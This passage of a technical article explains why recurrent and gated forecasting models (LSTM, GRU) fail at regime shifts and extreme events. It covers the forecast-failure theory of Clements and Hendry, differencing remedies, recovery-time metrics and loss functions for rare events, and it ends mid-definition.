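# How recurrent and gated forecasting models fail at sudden regime shifts and irregular events

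## What sequence forecasters learn, and the kinds of change that upset them

A sequence forecaster predicts future values of a series from its past values and, usually, other inputs. Hydrologists use such models to predict river flow from rainfall, grid operators to plan for the next day's demand, and banks to estimate how much prices will vary over the next week. Many of these models are recurrent neural networks, which process a series one step at a time and carry forward a numerical summary of the earlier steps. The two common kinds are the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design from 2014. Both are called gated because they use learned multipliers, or gates, to control how much of the summary the network keeps and how much new information it adds.

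These networks do well on ordinary data. A recurrent network won the M4 forecasting competition, and Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, found off-the-shelf versions competitive with standard statistical methods in many situations. They add that a complex model needs a long series from a comparatively stable system. Market crashes, record floods and policy changes break that condition, or seem to. A regime shift is an abrupt and lasting change in the process behind a series, but a flood may occur without any such change.

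### Forecasting from a window

Hewamalage and colleagues write the forecasting task as

$$\{x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+H}\} = F(x_1,\dots,x_T) + \epsilon$$

where $F$ is the function that the network approximates, $H$ is the horizon (the number of steps ahead) and $\epsilon$ is the error. With $H=1$ this is one-step forecasting. For longer horizons, Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, distinguish several strategies. A recursive forecaster predicts one step, feeds that prediction back in as if it were data, and repeats. A direct forecaster consists of $H$ separate models, one per step. A multi-step forecaster produces all $H$ values at once.

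If a rule that forecasts 50 plus half of the last value is applied recursively, a reading of 120 gives forecasts of 110, 105 and 102.5. If the 120 was a faulty reading, the error affects every forecast. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) has each of its nine architectures forecast all steps in one pass, partly to keep such accumulated error out of its results. The architectures use 24 past steps for a horizon of 4 and 96 for a horizon of 24.

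Those past steps are the input window. Training slides the window along the record, and each position supplies one example, consisting of a stretch of inputs and the outcome that followed. *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) used windows of 365 days of weather to predict one day's river discharge. Practitioners usually rescale the inputs, typically by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If those two numbers come from the training record and stay fixed afterwards, a shift makes them outdated too.

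The usual score is the mean squared error, the average of $(y-\hat y)^2$ over all examples, where $y$ is the outcome and $\hat y$ the forecast. The forecast that minimises it is the conditional mean, the average of the outcomes that follow a given history. If nine such outcomes are 10 and the tenth is 110, the best forecast is 20, a value that never occurs. (What this does to the learning of rare events is a question for the training view below.) Wolff and colleagues split the expected squared error for a given history into three parts:

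$$\mathrm{MSE}_h = \underbrace{E\big[(y_{t+h}-\mu_{t+h})^2\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\mu_{t+h}-\bar g_h)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{E\big[(g_h-\bar g_h)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $\mu_{t+h}$ is the conditional mean, $g_h$ the forecast of a model trained on one sample of data, and $\bar g_h$ the average forecast over many such samples. No model can reduce the expected error below the noise term. More data reduce the variance, but the formula assumes one fixed process. When a regime shift changes $\mu_{t+h}$ and the trained model stays the same, the resulting mismatch appears in the bias term, and more data from the old regime will not remove it.

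### Inside an LSTM cell

At each step $t$ an LSTM receives the input $x_t$, its own previous output $h_{t-1}$ and its previous cell state $c_{t-1}$, which is its internal memory. Baste and colleagues give the update as

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \qquad \text{(input gate)}$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \qquad \text{(forget gate)}$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \qquad \text{(candidate content)}$$
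$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \qquad \text{(output gate)}$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Training fits the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ squeezes it to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. A linear output layer turns $h_t$ into a forecast.

In this example, a single-unit cell reads a river gauge whose record has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Today's level is 110, so $x_t = 0.5$. The previous output is $h_{t-1}=0.2$, and $c_{t-1}=0.4$. Every $U$ is 0.5, so the previous output adds 0.1 to each sum.

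- Input gate, with $W_i=1$ and $b_i=0$: $\sigma(0.6)=0.65$. The cell will admit 65% of the new content.
- Forget gate, with $W_f=0.4$ and $b_f=1.7$: $\sigma(2.0)=0.88$. It will keep 88% of the old state.
- Candidate, with $W_g=1.2$ and $b_g=0$: $\tanh(0.7)=0.60$.
- Output gate, with $W_o=0.6$ and $b_o=0$: $\sigma(0.4)=0.60$.

The new cell state is $0.88\times0.4+0.65\times0.60=0.74$, and the new output is $0.60\times\tanh(0.74)=0.38$. An output layer with weight 1.5 and no offset turns this into 0.57, or about 111 on the gauge. The forecast is that the river will stay a little high.

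The forget gate largely determines how long an input matters. Baste and colleagues initialized the forget bias at 3. With the gate's other terms at zero, this gives $f_t=0.95$, so the cell loses half of any stored content in about 14 steps, though training then adjusts this rate.

The GRU drops the separate cell state and makes do with two gates. In the form that Petneházi (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, gives, with $r_t$ as the reset gate and $z_t$ as the update gate,

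$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\odot\tanh\big(W_h x_t + U_h(r_t\odot h_{t-1})+b_h\big)$$

The new output is a weighted average of the old output and a candidate. If the weight on the old output is $z_t=0.9$, the old output is 0.2 and the candidate is 0.6, the new output is 0.24.

In both designs the state changes at every step, but the weights stay fixed after training unless someone retrains the model. A gated network can therefore react to a change only in ways its weights allow, and only within the range of its bounded activations.

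### Four kinds of change

A small artificial example shows the differences. Suppose a series moves around a level of 100 and, on average, half of any deviation carries over to the next step. The best one-step forecast is then the rule from above, 50 plus half of the last value. Suppose a forecaster has learned this rule perfectly. The table shows four series and the learned rule's errors (outcome minus forecast) from the second value on. A semicolon marks where the disturbance begins.

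| Case | Series | Errors of the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location shift | 100, 101, 99; 120, 121, 119, 120 | 1, −1.5; 20.5, 11, 8.5, 10.5 |
| Change of volatility | 100, 101, 99; 108, 95, 110, 93 | 1, −1.5; 8.5, −9, 12.5, −12 |
| Impulse | 100, 101, 99; 120, 101, 99, 100 | 1, −1.5; 20.5, −9, −1.5, 0.5 |
| Extreme event, same process | 100, 101, 99; 120, 111, 105, 102 | 1, −1.5; 20.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5 |

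A location shift is a regime shift in the level around which the series moves, here from 100 to 120. After the first miss, the errors settle near 10 and stay positive, because the rule still pulls each forecast halfway back to 100. A change of volatility widens the swings without moving the level. The errors are large but cancel out, and no other point forecast would do better on average, but earlier estimates of the size of the errors are now too low.

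An impulse is a large disturbance lasting one or a few steps, after which the old pattern returns. It causes forecast errors when it arrives and again when the odd value serves as an input. The extreme event in the last row looks like an impulse but is not one. Suppose this process has always had a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of a shock that large. When the shock occurs, it fades at the usual rate, and the old rule is right again one step later.

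Three of the four series have the value 120 at the fourth step, with the same error of 20.5. Chen and Liu (1993) proved the general version of this coincidence in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*. They describe a disturbance of size $\omega$ whose effect $k$ steps later is $\omega\delta^k$. It is an impulse when $\delta=0$, a permanent level shift when $\delta=1$, and a temporary change for values in between. They also treat a shock that spreads through the series' own dynamics, as in the last row. When a disturbance occurs at the last observation, the size estimates for all the types equal the latest residual, so it takes later observations to tell which type it is.

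### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. With $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome, *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates covariate shift, in which $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ does not, from concept shift, in which $P(Y\mid X)$ changes and $P(X)$ stays stable. In river forecasting, a wetter decade over an unaltered basin is a covariate shift, while a new dam causes a concept shift because it changes the flow that the same rain produces. Some authors use "concept drift" for both, as *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) points out.

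The location shift changes the relation between recent values and the next one. The best forecast after a value of 110 used to be 105, and now it is 115. When a series is its own input, a change in this relation also changes the inputs one step later, because today's outcome is part of tomorrow's window. The definition in which one distribution changes and the other stays fixed therefore doesn't hold for such a series.

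The volatility change is a mixed case. The conditional mean stays the same, but the spread around it changes and the inputs spread out as well. A model that issues only point forecasts in effect faces unfamiliar inputs, while for a model that issues intervals, the relation it learned has changed. If the model forecasts volatility, as is common in finance, the same episode is a location shift in the target.

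An impulse briefly breaks the relation and leaves an unusual value among the inputs. That value stays there for one step under the simple rule above, or for up to a year in a 365-day window, unless the gates discard it sooner. An extreme event such as a record flood changes neither distribution, so "distribution shift" is an imprecise name for it. The model has seen few or no similar examples in training, and it must extrapolate if the values lie outside the training range.

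### Lasting breaks and temporary crises

Drift also varies in its timing. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial drifting data, distinguishes abrupt, gradual and incremental drift. Abrupt drift happens in a single step. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate for a while, and in incremental drift, the pattern changes slightly at every step. Drift is recurrent when an old pattern comes back.

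It can be hard to tell whether a change will last, even with the complete record. Britain's seat-belt law came into force in February 1983, and the number of drivers killed or seriously injured fell sharply. Balke (1991), in *Detecting Level Shifts in Time Series*, ran a standard outlier search on the monthly figures, and it classified the fall as a passing shock. His modified search found a permanent drop of about 18% beginning in January 1983. The standard search fails because it first fits a model to data that already contain the shift, and an ignored level shift looks like strong dependence on the previous value. If a series has no such dependence but its level jumps by three standard deviations halfway through, the estimated coefficient on the previous value tends to about 0.69 instead of 0. A linear forecaster fitted across such a break gives too much weight to the latest value, so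 it follows the next level shift faster but overreacts to the next passing shock.

Both kinds of change occur in financial markets. Lommers, El Harzli and Kim (2021), in *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research*, note that a changed market environment can alter relationships temporarily or permanently, and that some relationships disappear because investors trade on them. Those relationships are unlikely to return, whereas a crisis regime usually ends.

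Sri Lanka's default is a well-dated example. Ahamed, Hatheem and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Detection of Volatility Regimes and Sector-Level Asymmetry During Sovereign Default*, searched daily returns of the country's main share index from 2019 to 2025 for changes in variance, requiring each regime to last at least 126 trading days. They found breaks in February 2020, January 2022 and December 2022. Daily volatility was 0.56% before the pandemic, 1.42% during it, 2.19% in the 200 trading days around the default and 0.92% afterwards. Over the recovery as a whole, volatility stayed well above its pre-pandemic level.

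Volatility also behaved differently within the two crises. Ahamed and colleagues estimate that its persistence was 0.936 a day during the pandemic, which means a burst of volatility lost half its force in about ten days. During the default, persistence was 0.647, so a burst lost half its force in less than two days. Price falls also raised volatility more than price rises did during the default, but not during the pandemic. A forecaster that had learned how volatility behaves in a crisis from 2020 would therefore have met a different pattern in 2022. The search for the crisis dates used the whole series, so the dates rely on hindsight.

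The distinction has a practical side. After a lasting break the old data mislead, and there is a case for dropping them. If regimes return, data from the last crisis may be the most useful that a forecaster has. *FinStressTS* (2026), a synthetic benchmark, takes the second possibility as its model of markets. For a firm with average exposure to the market, the series follows

$$y_t = \phi\,y_{t-1} + m(s) + v(s)\,e_t$$

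where $s$ is the market's current state (up, stable or down), $m(s)$ and $v(s)$ are that state's mean and volatility terms, $\phi$ is the carry-over and $e_t$ is random noise. Other firms scale the two state terms up or down by fixed factors of their own. The state holds for a block of steps and then switches at random among the same three, so a model trained for long enough will have met all of them. Real markets offer no such assurance.

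### What an average hides

Most published comparisons report one error figure for a whole test period. For example, a test period might have 1,000 days, 20 of them in a crisis. Model A misses by 1 on ordinary days and by 6 in the crisis, while model B misses by 1.3 on ordinary days and by 3 in the crisis. The root mean squared error is 1.30 for A and 1.36 for B, so A ranks ahead of B even though its error in the crisis is twice as large.

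How much a crisis affects a model's overall score depends on the error measure. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2026), a study of industrial series, observes that squared error magnifies bursts of error quadratically, while absolute error treats them linearly. In the example, the crisis makes up 2% of the days but accounts for 11% of A's total absolute error and 42% of its total squared error. Squared error therefore reflects the crisis more strongly, but a single score still cannot show when the errors occurred.

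*Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting* (Chagas, Bento and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in real forecasts. The researchers used 16 models to predict five-day volatility for two cryptocurrencies and five exchange-traded funds, and sorted the test days into calm, intermediate and stress regimes. The LSTM had the lowest root mean squared error, followed by the GRU. They also ranked the models by how far the worst bias in any one regime exceeded what the overall figures would suggest, and on that measure the GRU came eighth and the LSTM thirteenth. In its worst regime, the LSTM underpredicted volatility by 0.006 on average, twice its overall bias.

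This is good evidence that averages hide bias, but rather weak evidence that gated networks fail under stress. The LSTM's worst regime was the intermediate one, which held more than half of the test days. Both networks tied for the best result on a score that weights underprediction in the most volatile tenth of outcomes. The reliability measure also has the overall bias in its denominator, so a model looks worse when its errors largely cancel out.

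A starker case comes from hydrology, where the Swiss LSTMs of Baste and colleagues reached a median efficiency of 0.84 in their test period, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean flow. A hybrid model, in which a network sets the parameters of a conceptual river model, reached 0.79. Yet the LSTMs never predicted a discharge above 60 mm a day under any rainfall the researchers tried, although the training data included discharges of up to 183 mm a day. Days above 73 mm made up about 0.01% of the training data, so they barely affect an average over ordinary years. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) concludes more generally that deployment depends on a model's worst failures, and calls for tests built around named scenarios such as a heat wave or a drifting sensor.

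Researchers explain these failures in four ways. Some hold that nobody could have foreseen the shift, so forecasters can be judged only on how quickly they recover. Others blame training that neglects rare events, a structure whose gates and bounded activations limit the response, or training data that were too narrow. These explanations can all be true, but they imply different answers to four questions. Can a better loss function or more varied data enable a network to produce values outside the range of its training data, or does its structure prevent this? Do simple models outperform it in a crisis, as one would expect if quick adjustment matters more than learned detail? Can detection and updating happen soon enough to be useful, when the first odd reading fits several kinds of change equally well? Do the network's stated intervals widen before the large errors, or only after them?

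## The view that shifts cannot be foreseen, so recovery is what counts

Economists have long known that a model can fit the past closely and then miss in the same direction for several years running. Michael Clements and David Hendry have studied this pattern since the early 1990s, later with Jennifer Castle. They call it forecast failure, meaning that forecasts become markedly worse than the model's past fit had led people to expect. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, conclude that unanticipated location shifts are the main cause. Other defects of a model matter much less, and a better fit to the past does not prevent forecast failure.

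Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue for this with an ordinary regression:

$$y_t = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i\,(z_{i,t-1}-\kappa_i) + \varepsilon_t$$

Each input $z_i$ enters as a deviation from its mean $\kappa_i$, so $\theta_0$ is the mean of $y$. If a forecaster leaves out half of the inputs, the forecasts stay unbiased because the missing terms average zero. The errors are larger, but they were equally large in the past data, so the forecaster expects them. A change in the slopes $\beta_i$ also makes the errors larger without biasing the forecasts. But a change in $\theta_0$ biases every later forecast by the same amount, even if the forecaster had every input and coefficient right until the shift.

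The 2016 paper also claims that a change in the input means $\kappa_i$ is harmless. This is true only if the forecaster recentres the inputs on their new means. A network that standardises its inputs with fixed means from the training record doesn't, so its forecasts can become biased.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) point out in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* that a change in a series' dynamics can cause a location shift. For example, a series that follows the rule "20 plus 0.8 times the last value" has a long-run mean of 100. If 0.8 becomes 0.85, the mean rises to about 133, even though the constant 20 hasn't changed.

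The theory is about systematic errors, but large errors also have other causes. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) notes that a test based on squared errors can indicate a breakdown when only the variance has changed.

### The bias, step by step

The simplest series with a level to return to is

$$y_t = \mu + \rho\,(y_{t-1}-\mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the carry-over and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the forecaster knows $\mu$ and $\rho$ exactly. After time $T$ the mean moves to $\mu+\delta$, and the model stays as it was. The next outcome and its forecast are

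$$y_{T+1} = \mu+\delta+\rho\,(y_T-\mu-\delta)+\varepsilon_{T+1}, \qquad \hat y_{T+1} = \mu+\rho\,(y_T-\mu)$$

and their difference is $(1-\rho)\delta+\varepsilon_{T+1}$. The last observation $y_T$ has dropped out, so the same subtraction gives the same bias at every later step, for as long as the model keeps the old $\mu$. In a forecast $h$ steps ahead, the last observation has weight $\rho^h$ instead of $\rho$, and the bias is $(1-\rho^h)\delta$. With $\rho=0.8$ and $\delta=10$, the bias is 2 at one step and 8.9 at ten, because the longer forecast rests almost entirely on the old mean.

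The table follows a series that was at 100 when its mean shifted to 110, with noise omitted. The last column is for the differenced forecast, which is derived below.

| Steps after the shift | Outcome | Forecast with the old mean | Differenced forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 103.6 | 101.6 | 103.6 |
| 3 | 104.9 | 102.9 | 104.9 |
| 4 | 105.9 | 103.9 | 105.9 |

At the second step the series rises from 102 to 103.6, while the old model forecasts a fall to 101.6. After a shift, forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data, as Hendry (2004) noted in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*. The series here approaches its new level gradually. In the earlier example, with a level of 100 and a carry-over of one half, the series jumped to 120 at once, so the first error was the whole shift. The later errors settled at $(1-0.5)\times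 20 = 10$, matching the formula.

### Differencing and its price

The remedy that Hendry proposed is to keep the fitted coefficients and remove the mean. Subtracting the equation for one step from the equation for the next gives

$$\Delta y_{T+1} = \rho\,\Delta y_T + \varepsilon_{T+1}-\varepsilon_T$$

where $\Delta y_T = y_T-y_{T-1}$. The mean has cancelled, provided that it was the same at both steps. The differenced forecast is therefore $y_T+\rho\,\Delta y_T$, with error $\varepsilon_{T+1}-\varepsilon_T$. This error averages zero, but its variance is $2\sigma^2$, twice that of the original model in quiet times.

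A forecast made just before the shift gains nothing from differencing. It has the same bias, $(1-\rho)\delta$, and more noise. Once the latest observation comes from the new regime, the bias is gone. (After an immediate jump, such as the one to 120, it takes one more step, because the jump itself first enters $\Delta y_T$ and the forecast overshoots.) Comparing the two mean squared errors from then on gives

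$$(1-\rho)^2\delta^2+\sigma^2 \quad\text{against}\quad 2\sigma^2$$

so differencing pays only if $(1-\rho)|\delta|$ exceeds $\sigma$. In the example, with a bias of 2, it cuts the mean squared error from 5 to 2 if $\sigma=1$ and raises it from 13 to 18 if $\sigma=3$. The threshold is the same at every horizon, since the bias of the old model and the extra noise of the differenced one both grow by the factor $(1-\rho^h)/(1-\rho)$.

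Practitioners had reached the same forecast using an intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In this case the result is again $y_T+\rho\,\Delta y_T$. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, recall that critics in the 1960s called such corrections "con adjustments". Hendry was also sceptical, and once challenged a forecaster at the US Federal Reserve to explain why a good model should need them. He changed his mind after advising a parliamentary committee on economic forecasting in 1991.

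Clements and Hendry explain that differencing succeeds because the new regime generated the latest observation, which therefore already reflects the shift and any inputs the forecaster has missed. They concede that a purely differenced device "closely tracks outcomes after the event" and does not really forecast. It also overreacts to one-off errors. If a faulty sensor adds 10 to the latest reading and $\rho=0.8$, the old rule's next forecast is 8 too high and the differenced forecast is 18 too high. To get the benefit without this risk, a forecaster has to tell a passing shock from a new regime, which takes time.

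### Recessions, unemployment and inflation

Castle, Clements and Hendry fitted models to British data from 1958 to 2007, then forecast annual growth one quarter ahead through the 2008 recession and up to the spring of 2011. A vector autoregression, which forecasts growth, inflation and interest rates jointly from their past values, had a root mean squared error of 2.04 percentage points. The differenced version, with the same coefficients, had an error of 1.14. Adding terms for past breaks to the undifferenced version improved its fit to the past but raised its forecast error to 2.62. An intercept correction reduced the error of a simple autoregression from 1.65 to 0.98.

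A random walk, which repeats the last value, scored 1.61. The learned coefficients were therefore worth keeping, and only the anchor to the old mean made the forecasts worse. This matters for the comparison with neural networks because people often cite this line of work as a general argument for naive forecasts.

British unemployment from 2009 to 2014 gave the opposite result. Output had fallen by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, and its relation to interest rates and growth stayed stable. With no location shift in the data, the best model had an error of 0.79 points, and an intercept correction raised it to 1.13. The error grew by a factor of 1.43, close to the $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ that the theory predicts when nothing shifts. With only six yearly forecasts, the close match is probably luck, but an increase is expected. In two earlier periods when unemployment did shift, 1944–49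 and 1975–80, the robust methods forecast more accurately.

Newer data support the point that past fit is a poor guide to accuracy after a break. *4Cast Lab* (2026) tested ten models on US unemployment across a break. Cross-validation on the training period selected linear models, which were 9 to 35% worse than the random walk on the test data. No method beat the random walk by more than 1% one step ahead. But gradient boosting, an ensemble of decision trees, beat it by 19% twelve steps ahead, so naive forecasts can be beaten after a break.

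Recovery can be quick when the forecaster looks at the pattern of the errors. Castle, Doornik and Hendry modelled the logarithm of British consumer prices as a trend that could bend. Their procedure adds an intercept correction after one large miss, then tries a new trend in place of the corrections after two misses of the same sign. A trend they selected this way in spring 2022 tracked prices for another 16 months, through the peak of inflation and most of its decline, with a root mean squared error of 0.47%. They already knew the outcomes, and for one of the four breaks they backdated the start of the new trend after inspecting the misses, so a forecaster working at the time would probably have done somewhat worse.

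### How far the algebra carries over to an LSTM

The derivation assumes a linear rule with a fixed mean $\mu$. A trained LSTM has fixed weights but no explicit $\mu$, and its forecast is a nonlinear function of the whole input window.

A linear forecaster with a longer window has a bias of $(1-A)\delta$ once every value in the window comes from the new regime, where $A$ is the sum of its weights on the past values. The old rule has $A=\rho$. The differenced forecast puts a weight of $1+\rho$ on the latest value and $-\rho$ on the one before, so $A=1$ and there is no bias. But the differenced forecast also has fixed weights, and an LSTM could learn a close approximation to it over its usual range. Frozen weights therefore produce the persistent bias only if the network has also learned to pull its forecasts towards a particular level.

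When the training record has one stable level, pulling forecasts toward that level lowers the training error, because ignoring it doubles the noise variance in the forecast error. The pull helps less when the record has many shifts. Balke's result on ignored level shifts shows the same for linear models. Engineers can also remove the pull by subtracting each window's mean from the inputs and adding it back to the forecast. Shifting the entire window by $\delta$ then shifts the forecast by $\delta$.

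For an LSTM without such a step, let $G(m)$ be its average forecast when the whole window fluctuates around the level $m$. Its one-step bias after the shift is $\mu+\delta-G(\mu+\delta)$. If the forecaster was unbiased before the shift and the shift is small, this is roughly $(1-s)\delta$, where $s$ is the slope of $G$ at the old level and corresponds to $\rho$. No such formula holds for large shifts, because the gates respond differently to unfamiliar values. Bounded activations may also flatten $G$, in which case the bias grows almost one for one with the shift.

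The formula also leaves out the transition, when the window contains values from both regimes. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) studied this period using pairs of artificial monthly series that differed only by one level shift. NHITS, a neural network without recurrence that forecasts from the last 18 values, did much worse when the shift lay inside those 18 values, while older shifts hardly affected it. AutoETS, a statistical smoothing method fitted to the full history, coped far better with a shift six months old. For an LSTM with a 365-day window, the transition could last up to a year. But the older shifts were also in the history available for training, so the experiment doesn't show how a network performs when all its training came before the shift.

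*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) examines whether training can prepare a network to adapt to shifts while its weights stay fixed. It uses binary sequences whose odds switch without notice and compares the network with the best possible Bayesian predictor. *LSTM-Based Detection of Structural Breaks in Property Insurance Loss Reserving* (2026) gives a theorem in which an LSTM detects a break sooner than the chain ladder, insurers' usual method of projecting claims from past patterns, provided that pretraining has already covered the new regime. Under that condition, the model has already been trained on that kind of shift, so the dispute becomes how broad the training data can be.

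The European gas crisis is a less artificial case. *Interval Forecasts for Gas Prices in the Face of Structural Breaks* (2024) found that neural networks did reasonably well before prices and volatility rose in the summer of 2022, but that simpler models clearly outperformed them during and after the rise. The LSTM did worst. The paper attributes this to the LSTM's long memory, an explanation that fits the algebra but that the paper only assumes. The best model was an ARMA-APARCH model, which describes volatility as returning to a long-run level. Clements and Hendry list models of this family among those that fail after location shifts, so their theory alone would not have predicted the ranking.

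### Recovery time and the case against universal models

If the first miss is unavoidable, it is natural to measure how long a model takes to recover. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to make recovery time the main test of a forecaster's adaptability. They criticize universal time-series models, which developers train on series from many fields and then apply to new ones without further training. They argue that these models treat time series as a modality, like images, when time series share only a format. A cat remains a cat when it moves across an image, but no comparable regularity holds for time series from all fields. For example, multiplying financial returns by a constant leaves them plausible, while doing the same to a heart recording may turn a healthy trace into a pathological one. Without a shared regularity, they argue, a universal model would need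 a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the series.

They add that a model often can't tell from the numbers which field its data come from. Their example is the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which could be a price drifting upwards or a controlled system approaching a target of 10. The example does not quite work, because under their equation the controlled system's steps shrink as it nears the target, so a path that starts with 1 and 2 continues with 2.9, 3.7 and 4.4. The general worry still stands, since noise could hide the difference in a short window.

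Dai and colleagues' "autoregressive blindness bound" bears on regime shifts. If an outside intervention drives a system and a model is given only the system's past values, the model's error has a minimum that rises with the size and variance of the intervention. They acknowledge that this may look like a tautology, since no model can account for what it doesn't observe, but argue that the bound refutes a belief implicit in universal models that enough data can substitute for observing the intervention.

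That reply is fair for a unique shock, but it does not support the paper's conclusion that models relying on history alone are structurally incapable of adapting to regime shifts. In the worked example, nobody could have avoided the first error of 2, but the differenced forecast avoided the later ones using only past values, because the effect of the intervention was by then in the data. The paper is also wrong to blame the trouble on mixing fields, since the forecaster in the example had one series and the correct equation for it.

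The proposal to measure recovery survives these objections. For a break at time $t_I$, Dai and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{TTR} = \min\{k \ge 1 : E(t_I+k) \le E_{\text{baseline}}\}$$

where $E(t)$ is the model's error at time $t$ and $E_{\text{baseline}}$ is its average error in a stable period before the break. This captures exactly what an average over a whole test period hides. As written, however, the definition lets a single lucky forecast count as recovery. Take the model with a permanent bias of 2 and normally distributed noise with $\sigma=1$. Its average absolute error before the shift was 0.80. After the shift, it has an 11% chance at each step of an error no larger than that, so it has a 70% chance of "recovering" within ten steps without having adapted at all.

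The baseline is also a problem, because each model has to match only its own earlier error, which favours models that were poor to begin with. If the new regime is noisier, even the best possible forecaster's average error will never return to its earlier level. Dai and colleagues recognise the problem of chance recoveries and suggest also measuring the share of real breaks that a system flags, but a system that raised an alarm at every step would score perfectly on this measure. A better test would average the errors at each step after a shift, over many shifts, and compare them with those of a forecaster fitted to the new regime. Outside simulations, few series contain enough dated shifts for this.

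### Shocks that give warning

Many shocks come with warning, but the argument so far assumes they don't. Rain falls upstream hours or days before a river peaks, and governments publish the date of a new tax or traffic law in advance. Clements and Hendry themselves observe that a structural break depends as much on the model as on the process. If a model includes a variable that switches on when the regime changes, with the right coefficient, its parameters stay constant and it has no break.

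Castle, Clements and Hendry argue that forecasting a break is difficult because six requirements must be met. The break must be predictable, relevant information must exist, and the forecaster must have it in time. The model must already use that information, there must be a workable way to choose the model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. An announced law easily meets the third requirement, but if there has been no similar law, there is no data from which to estimate the size of its effect. Castle, Clements and Hendry also report that modelling the course of a break already under way has not done much better than differencing, because the forecaster must assume the shape of the change and estimate it from a handful of observations.

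Castle, Doornik and Hendry's model missed the jump in British prices in April 2022 by a wide margin, since its only inputs were dates and past prices. By the time anyone could have observed the jump, Russia had invaded Ukraine and energy costs had risen, and they write that the shift would not have been a surprise. The model's failure is evidence about its inputs and doesn't prove that the shift was unforeseeable.

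The argument for recovery is thus strongest for lasting shifts with no usable precursor, where one miss is unavoidable and the harm comes from the misses that follow. It is weak for floods, because the rainfall that causes a flood is usually among the model's inputs and the peak may last only a day. A forecast that becomes accurate the day after the peak doesn't help the people downstream.

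## The view that training neglects rare events

When a model is given rainfall data but still fails to predict a flood, many researchers blame its training. They give two reasons that are easy to confuse: squared error favours a forecast between the ordinary outcome and the extreme one, and rare events provide too few examples to learn from.

### Ten storms and one forecast

Suppose ten storms give the model identical inputs, but nine bring a flow of 10 and one brings 100. The forecast that minimises squared error is again the mean, 19, which is nearly double the usual flow and less than a fifth of the flood. Minimising absolute error instead gives the median, 10, which is even further from the flood.

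"Neglect" is a slightly odd word for this, because the flood already strongly influences the forecast. With a forecast of 19, the flood is only one of the ten storms but accounts for nine tenths of the total squared error. The model fails because nothing in its inputs distinguishes the tenth storm from the others, and no loss function can supply that information.

The second complaint applies when the inputs do contain a sign of the rare event. If the tenth storm fell on saturated soil and the model receives soil moisture, the best forecasts are 10 and 100, and squared error rewards a network for learning both. But the network has few such cases to learn from. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) reports that more than 90% of its training samples contain only weak events. In *Modeling Extreme Events in Time Series Prediction*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2019)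 trained a GRU on climate data and found that it either kept its forecasts within the normal range or reproduced the extremes in the training data and did badly on new ones.

Emphasizing extremes in training can help a network learn a warning sign if one exists. If none exists, the added emphasis can only raise the forecast for all ten storms. Few of the papers below separate these two cases, which makes their results harder to interpret.

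### The extreme value loss

Ding and colleagues blame the squared loss itself. Minimising it amounts to assuming that outcomes scatter around the forecast in a bell curve of constant width. They infer that the trained network treats outcomes as if they came from

$$\hat P(Y)=\frac1N\sum_t \mathcal N(y_t,\hat\tau^2)$$

a curve built by placing a small bell over each observed value. Observations in the tail are few and far apart, so the curve fits badly there, and the network gives extremes too little probability. Weighting the extremes more heavily amounts to repeating them in the data. The network then overstates their frequency and mistakes ordinary days for extremes.

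The proof is loose because it puts $\hat P(Y)$ into Bayes' rule but keeps the true $P(X\mid Y)$ and $P(X)$, although the three cannot vary independently. A network as capable as the proof assumes would learn the conditional mean. The warning about heavier weights is still sound. If training counts the flood nine times, the best forecast for each of the ten storms is 55.

Their remedy has the network predict an indicator $u_t$, between 0 and 1, of whether a high extreme is coming. With $v_t=1$ if it comes and $v_t=0$ if it doesn't, the extreme value loss is

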